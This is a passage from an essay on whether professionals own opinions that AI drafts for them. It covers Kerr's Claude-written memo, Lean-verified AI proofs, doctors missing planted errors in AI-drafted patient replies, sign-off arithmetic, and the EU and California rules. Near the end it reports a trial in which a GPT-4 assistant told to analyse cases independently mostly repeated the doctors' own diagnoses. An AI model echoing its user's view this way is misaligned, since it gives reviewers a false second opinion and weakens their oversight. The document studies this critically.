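Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, but objected that journals have no public way to verify who chose them. A rule requiring human authorship would rely on pledges and editors' hunches, and would favour people editors already trust. This problem is serious for a journal, but less so for somebody deciding which of a dozen emailed drafts to open, because she can go by what she knows of the senders.

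### Thirty rounds of prompting

In April 2026, the law professor Orin Kerr, who compared publishing AI text to miming a saxophone solo, had to decide what to do with some AI text of his own. He describes how this happened in *What Do You Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (Kerr, 2026). In 2021 he had published an article on what lawyers argued about the privilege against self-incrimination at Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, relying on a shorthand transcript by a lawyer named Robertson. He then learned that another lawyer, Carpenter, had also published a transcript. If the two transcripts disagreed, his article might be wrong, but comparing them would take a lot of time.

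He gave the job to Claude. It took about 30 rounds of prompting over a few hours, he writes in *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026). His spot checks kept turning up errors. He made more progress once he had Claude put screenshots of matching passages side by side, although at first it matched only about a third of them correctly. He ended up with a 22-page memo stating that the transcripts agreed on everything that mattered to his article.

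Kerr did not think he could publish the memo as its sole author. "Even if I checked it, I didn't write it", he wrote. Listing Claude as a co-author also seemed odd to him. He considered calling himself a "prompter-director", writing an introduction to explain how the memo came about, and attaching the memo with a label saying that AI wrote it. He preferred to make the comparison himself, using the memo as a guide, if he could find the time.

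By the ICMJE's criteria he was closer to being an author than he thought, because he had set the question and critically reviewed the drafts. His reluctance partly reflects his field. Hurshman and colleagues observe that in law, people generally assume everyone named on a paper wrote some of it.

Whether Kerr owned the opinion that the transcripts agree is a separate question. Where he compared two screenshots himself, he based his opinion on the transcripts. But screenshots of matching passages can't reveal an argument that Claude overlooked. Kerr did ask Claude to list anything that appeared in only one transcript, but he hadn't read Carpenter's, so he relied almost entirely on Claude for the list's completeness. His proposed label suits this situation well, because he would vouch for how he made the memo but only relay its conclusions.

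### Proofs that nobody follows

A reader who doubts Kerr's memo has to read through both transcripts. Mathematicians increasingly have an alternative, because a computer can check some AI-written work.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. About 45 per cent of all the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians.

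Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To produce one in Lean, somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language and then a proof detailed enough for the program to verify every step. Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so it would normally catch a sign error that broke an argument. People used to write such code by hand, and the formal proof of Hales's best-known theorem, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

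OpenAI's new result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that some solutions blow up, roughly meaning that a quantity in them grows without limit in a finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible" but say there is now little doubt the result is correct, because a Lean version came with it.

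Suppose a mathematician runs that code, sees that it compiles and tells a colleague that the theorem is true. She believes it because Lean accepted the proof, not because of the argument in it. She doesn't own that argument, since she cannot explain it or adapt it to a slightly different equation. She is still open to rejecting it, because if a step had been wrong, the code would not have compiled and she would have said so. Her colleague therefore has an excellent reason to believe her, and he can run the code himself if he wants to challenge her.

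What she does own is the more modest opinion that Lean has verified this statement. Even that can take effort. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a far larger machine. (Lean is also software, and in 2026 its developers had to deal with a bug in the part that guarantees its proofs are sound.)

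A checked proof can provide much of the assurance of correctness that Schwitzgebel expects from an author's expertise. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can verify every result they need, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. When a proof is written in Lean code, they can rely on it even if a stranger or a machine wrote it.

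### What was proved, and why it matters

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to judge whether that is the statement everyone had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would come to light, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code also required a and b to be equal, the theorem would be true and a good student could prove it. The proof would compile, and it would fall far short of Fermat.

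Among OpenAI's results, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

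Even reading a formal theorem's statement may be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Somebody would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure the code states the classification correctly. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

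People also have to decide what a correct result is good for. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalizing a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company used AI to finish the job. The team found it easier to throw away the company's code and start again than to clean it up. They want formal proofs that mathematicians can generalize, connect to other subjects and learn from. In the Daily Nous discussion, Kenny Easwaran recalled talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, and only about ten were worth reading. AI systems may learn to identify the papers worth reading, but a compiler can't check that judgment.

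### Opinions with no outside checker

Matthew Braham asked in the same discussion why philosophers should treat AI's work differently from the way mathematicians do. An AI model had recently helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials, by finding a counterexample, and mathematicians had simply started checking it. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers can debate most of their claims but can't check them in that way. Braham replied that they can check some, such as whether two formulations of a principle are equivalent. Both have a point, and professional opinions also contain some claims that can be checked and others that can only be debated.

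The bridge engineer's arithmetic is like a proof because anyone with her figures can repeat it. But somebody has to look at the bridge to judge whether those figures describe the rusted steel and whether the girder is the part most likely to fail. Those questions are more like asking whether a Lean statement expresses what its author meant.

A prognosis is harder to check. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can verify the figure when she signs, and even the patient's survival would be weak evidence, since it would be only twice as likely if the true figure were 60 per cent. But a hospital can compare a system's forecasts with outcomes over hundreds of patients, and a doctor can then rely on that record, as a pathologist can with diagnoses. She still has to judge whether her patient resembles the ones in the record.

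An opinion on the standard of care, meaning what a competent professional would have done, lacks even a delayed check of this kind. The engineer in the Houston case wrote about whether 3M had inspected the gas detectors properly. The explosion could not settle that, since gas can ignite even after careful inspections, and careless ones may do no harm for years. A developer could test an AI system's opinions on such questions only against experts' opinions. If the engineer who signs has not formed his own judgement, a court can't make up for that by running a program. It has to question him until it becomes clear that he hasn't, or find an expert who has formed one.

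## Doctors who sign messages drafted by AI

A family doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient rarely has to defend it to anyone, unlike an engineer who writes about the standard of care and may have to defend his opinion for hours in a deposition. The doctor may approve dozens of these replies in a week, and often her own reading is the only check before a reply goes out.

Biro and colleagues tested this check in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, describes the method. Twenty primary care doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the doctors corrected them before "sending" the replies.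 On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four.

The errors were factual mistakes or omissions that could harm a patient, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). It adds that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. In roughly another 20 to 30 per cent of cases, then, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. Editing can feel like checking, and 90 per cent of the doctors said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy.

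The study was small, no real patient depended on the replies, and the result might have been different with four other errors. But it tested openness to rejection directly, by giving doctors drafts they should have rejected.

An expert should notice any error that a competent doctor would find if she read the reply properly, even if most doctors miss it. One of the twenty doctors did find all four errors, and most doctors may be too rushed to read the replies properly.

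### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias act on a system's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag.

An AI's suggestions can strongly influence a doctor's judgment. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience protected them only partly.

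Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9 per cent. The others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

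The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone. It also included no untrained doctors, who might have been misled even more.

Other reviewers have done much better. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted them, and cardiologists working with the system made fewer errors overall. Many were mild inventions, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the 6.5 per cent presumably excludes any that nobody noticed. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that doctors in general fail as often as those in Biro's simulation.

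### Three jobs for one signature

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An AI assistant drafts a reply that says yes, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The doctor's signature on the reply is supposed to do three things.

It should catch errors. A doctor who compares the draft with the patient's list of medicines will probably see the problem.

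The doctor's review should also add an independent judgement. A doctor who reads the patient's question and decides, before looking at the draft, that the patient should avoid ibuprofen has a view that did not come from the assistant. This often catches errors too, but if she and the assistant both learned from the same outdated guideline, she can think for herself and still approve the mistake. A reviewer with a good checklist can also catch a wrong dose without having any view on the treatment.

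Finally, signing the reply is enough to make the doctor responsible for it. If the patient starts bleeding, she knows whom to complain to, and the hospital knows whose work to examine.

The last job can therefore succeed completely while the first two fail. If the messages in Biro's simulation had been real, a doctor would have been responsible for every faulty reply, including those sent unchanged. Responsibility still gives patients a remedy, and it may make reviewers more careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But if a hospital gives a doctor more drafts than she can read, holding her responsible for the errors mainly protects whoever set her workload.

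### The arithmetic of sign-off

How much a signature improves a pile of drafts depends on two chances. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong draft, and *f* the chance that she stops a right one. If 10 per cent of the drafts are wrong, the share of signed drafts that are wrong is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9(1 − f)]

The fraction is the number of wrong drafts the doctor lets through divided by the number of messages she signs. An error rate of 10 per cent is plausible. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use AI to write up their consultations, and 44 per cent said they find errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation, though about half considered the errors minor.

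The table shows what different reviewers would do with 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong.

| d | f | Wrong drafts signed | Right drafts signed | Share of signed drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 0.02 | 65 | 882 | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 882 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 15 | 180 | 7.7% |

Seven of Biro's 20 doctors fixed the error that the group caught most often, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.35. At that rate, signing removes only about a third of the problem. A *d* of 0.9 is achievable in some settings. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that senior radiologists found 89.3 per cent of the errors that researchers had inserted into 200 radiology reports. Their job was easier because they were reading to find errors, and some were spelling mistakes.

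When *d* equals *f*, the reviewer is as likely to stop a right draft as a wrong one, so the two factors cancel and the error rate stays at 10 per cent. This is obvious for a reviewer who signs everything, but it is also true of one who sends back half her drafts at random, even though she would look much more conscientious.

The last row of the table is a milder case of the same thing. Even when a reviewer discards most drafts, the few she signs can be hardly more reliable than the rest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from audit logs at a New York health system, that 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that AI drafted for them. They may have disliked the tone or found it quicker to write their own, so a low rate of use doesn't show that they were catching errors.

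The same two numbers measure what a patient can learn from a signature. Dividing the chance that the doctor signs a right draft by the chance that she signs a wrong one gives

0.98 / 0.65 = 1.5

for the weaker reviewer, and 0.98 / 0.1 = 9.8 for the better one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the signature was no evidence at all. An expert who is open to rejecting drafts will have a *d* well above her *f*, although *d* also counts errors too obscure for any expert to notice.

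The formula leaves out what happens to the drafts the doctor stops. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others directly, and told the AI how to change the rest. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, so a doctor who correctly sends a draft back may get one with a different mistake. Many of the edits adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations rather than correcting errors, and an error count would miss that contribution.

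### Ten signatures on one answer

If one signature is weak evidence, a client might ask for more. Suppose the road authority gets letters from ten engineers, each of whom is wrong about such bridges one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about this bridge is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if all ten put the plans through the same assistant and sign its answer, and the assistant is wrong one time in ten, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten, the same as if the authority had asked for only one letter.

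(An assistant may give different engineers different answers, so the letters might not agree perfectly. They would still share whatever mistakes the assistant makes consistently.)

Suppose instead that each engineer checks the draft and has a 35 per cent chance of catching an error in it. If they caught errors independently, about 1.3 per cent of wrong drafts (0.65¹⁰) would get past all ten. At the other extreme, 35 per cent of errors might be obvious to everyone and the rest invisible to everyone. Ten engineers would then catch no more than one would, and 65 per cent of wrong drafts would get through.

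Real reviewers are somewhere in between, because a mistake that is hard for one to see tends to be hard for the others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which software engineers found the same pattern. They ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

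Amoei and colleagues apply the point to a doctor and an AI system. In their invented example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases and the system in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071

or about 0.7 per cent of cases. They are in fact both wrong in 1.5 per cent, roughly twice as many, so a hospital that assumed independence would be overestimating its protection. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly here, since one may fail on the cases that doctors get right and the other on the cases that doctors also get wrong.

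Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of doctors and AI models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors were more similar to one another than to the doctors' errors, so a doctor may be a better check on an AI system than a second AI system. She loses this advantage if she adopts the system's answer, because she then makes the same errors.

The doctor's opinion can also influence the assistant's. In a trial of 70 American doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had some of them diagnose written cases and then paste their answers into a customized version of GPT-4 for a second opinion. The assistant had been instructed to analyse each case independently first. Yet in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it answered the same cases without seeing a doctor's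 view. When the assistant agrees with a doctor, it may therefore only be repeating her opinion.

### Two laws that count on a human check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

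These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. Systems covered by EU product safety law, including many medical devices, have until August 2028. A general assistant that drafts an engineer's letter would probably not count as high-risk.

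Under Article 14, a signature is not enough, because people must be able to reject what a system produces. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Qazi's doctors had spent 20 hours learning about AI's weaknesses, and the writers in the autocomplete experiments shifted their opinions even after a warning. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Even if a company gives its reviewers a clear explanation and a large "reject" button, they might still approve nearly everything.

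California's law on AI-drafted police reports is narrower and already in force (full text in AGORA's *California SB 524*). Police departments had to adopt a policy by 1 January 2026, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). A report written fully or partly by AI must include the program's name and a statement that AI was used. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which video or audio the draft was based on. No draft other than the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

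An officer's signature turns the program's text into her own account and makes her clearly responsible for it. But she was usually at the scene, so she is a witness as well as a reviewer. The draft might say that a man "reached towards his waistband" because the program interpreted a blurred movement that way. If she reads this before trying to recall the arrest, she may come to remember him doing it. In England, proposals for civil courts would have a witness of fact declare that AI did not influence the substance of her evidence, whereas California lets AI write the first version of an officer's account.

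The law's best feature is that it makes police departments keep the first draft. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, points out that judges and defence lawyers can use the draft to see which parts the officer wrote. If the report mentions a weapon and the draft doesn't, a lawyer can ask the officer where that detail came from. The draft is less informative if the officer didn't change it. The law also doesn't list prompts among the records departments must keep, so a lawyer in California could have the draft and the footage without knowing whether the officer asked for a neutral summary or one that justified the arrest.

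### When review lowers accuracy

The patient with the sore knee might say she doesn't care whose opinion she gets, as long as it is right. If the assistant is the better judge, her doctor could do harm by overruling it, just as the pathologist could by overruling her diagnostic system.

Good evidence supports this worry. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Radiologists had a similar result. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team compared an AI system with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than 78 per cent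 of them by one standard measure, yet using it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its findings too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75 per cent without AI and 82 or 85 per cent with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI gave an answer first. The AI alone had the highest average score, though the difference could have been due to chance. The systems tested are now old. If current ones are more accurate, the patient's argument is stronger than the trials suggest.

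Review can add more errors than it prevents when the assistant is rarely wrong. Suppose the weaker reviewer in the table, who stops 35 per cent of wrong drafts and 2 per cent of right ones, replaces each draft she stops with her own answer, which is right three times in four (an invented figure). If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, she lets 65 of them through and stops 53 drafts in total. About 13 of her replacements are wrong, so patients receive 78 wrong answers instead of the 100 they would have received without review. Now suppose the assistant improves, so that only 10 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, and she reviews as before. She lets 6 or 7 of the wrong drafts through and stops about 23 drafts, some 20 of which were right. About 6 of her replacements are wrong, so patients receive 12 wrong answers instead of 10.

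The objection is therefore right that ownership doesn't guarantee accuracy and can reduce it. For some kinds of message, a hospital may do best to let a well-tested system answer without a doctor's approval. Rajpurkar proposes something similar for X-rays, with AI reading the cases it is confident about and radiologists reading the rest.

But people who can judge cases without the system's help have to establish that only 10 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, and notice if the figure rises after a software update. If every doctor in a hospital adopts the drafts, the hospital can count how often its doctors agree with the system but not how often the system is right. So it needs doctors to judge a sample of cases independently, even when it would be a mistake to have them do this for every case.

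The trials also gave doctors and AI systems the relevant history, examination and test results in writing. A patient who asks about her knee may not mention that she takes warfarin, and her doctor may remember that she fell last month. Everett and colleagues did not test the gathering of such information, which they acknowledge is a central part of diagnosis.

If a doctor's review adds nothing, the hospital should leave her name off and label the answer as the system's, just as the pathologist was open about relaying a diagnosis.

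### Remedies and their evidence

If a doctor's review is worth keeping, a hospital can try to improve it. Any change has to be quick, because the drafts are meant to save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, warns that errors in drafts can already take up doctors' time.

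Warning reviewers about particular drafts is the remedy with the most direct support from a trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests and saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure.

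The AI models behind a warning light may miss the same things the doctor would miss. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI models compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They were fairly good at telling a correct note from one with something added or altered, but close to guessing when the only fault was a missing fact. Clinicians aren't reliable at this either. In a preliminary review study from *CARE* (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, three clinicians found 50.4 per cent of omissions with the source document beside them. If a reply fails to mention bleeding, a green light could make the doctor less likely to think of it.

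#### Recording a view first

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians write down their own judgement in every case before they see the model's, for the same reasons that the engineer works from the plans before she opens a draft. The evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own answer first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

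That trial was a poor test of whether recording a view helps doctors catch errors, because the AI was usually right and following it usually helped. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases after they consulted the AI, so recording a view didn't always stop them from switching to a worse answer. A better trial would plant errors in the advice and compare doctors who answer before seeing it with doctors who answer after.

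The record can be short. For the patient on warfarin, "no ibuprofen, suggest paracetamol, ask about bruising" would be enough. It would also help the doctor catch omissions, since a doctor who has written "ask about bruising" will notice if the draft leaves it out. Similarly, Fox and colleagues found that AI models detected more missing facts when they first listed what the transcript established and then looked for each item in the note. Even the better of the two methods caught only 36.9 per cent of faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of good ones. The doctor should also keep her note out of the prompt, because GPT-4 readily repeated doctors' own diagnoses to them.

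Telling people to think harder has a poor record. Amoei and colleagues mention a 2014 trial in which medical students learned "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for questioning one's first impression, but made no fewer diagnostic errors.

#### Planted errors

Biro's method can also test reviewers during ordinary work. A hospital could occasionally slip a faulty draft into a doctor's queue, record whether she stops it, and have the software hold it back from the patient if she doesn't. Of these remedies, only this one measures *d* directly. The hospital would also have to count the good drafts she stops, or it would reward doctors for rejecting everything.

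Judging one doctor takes many planted errors. If her true rate is 35 per cent and the hospital plants 20 errors, her measured rate could easily be from about 15 to 55 per cent. With 100 errors, the range narrows to about 26 to 44 per cent. A department can collect that many much faster than one doctor can, so the method suits departments better. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the assistant really makes, because doctors who learn to spot planted wrong doses may get no better at noticing a missing warning.

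Biro's study and the radiology test show that planted errors can reveal how well people review. Neither shows that planting errors makes people review better, though people probably read more carefully if they know the next draft could be a test.

#### Questioning the signer

The evidence for questioning doctors about the messages they sign comes from court cases rather than experimental trials. A few questions showed that the patent expert could not explain "obvious" and that the witness in Matter of Weber could not say how Copilot had reached its figures. A senior doctor could spend two minutes asking the signing doctor questions such as "Would your answer change if the patient weren't taking warfarin?" This tests whether the doctor understands the message and can answer for it, which planted errors don't test. But a doctor could answer well without having read the draft, so the senior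 doctor would also need to ask what the doctor checked.

#### Keeping drafts and prompts

Records let somebody find out later how an error reached a patient, but they don't stop it from getting there. In the Houston case, the engineer's 350 pages of ChatGPT logs showed what he had asked for, which his finished report did not. There is no comparable evidence that people review more carefully because they know someone is keeping their drafts.

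*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians correct names, doses and test details in AI-drafted notes, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move passages under other headings. Counting changed words would therefore make a doctor who reformats everything look more careful than one who corrects a single dose. Keeping the doctor's first note with the prompt, the draft and the reply she sent would be more useful. If she wrote "no ibuprofen" and then approved a reply that allowed it, the hospital could see that either the draft had changed her answer or she hadn't read it, and could ask her which.
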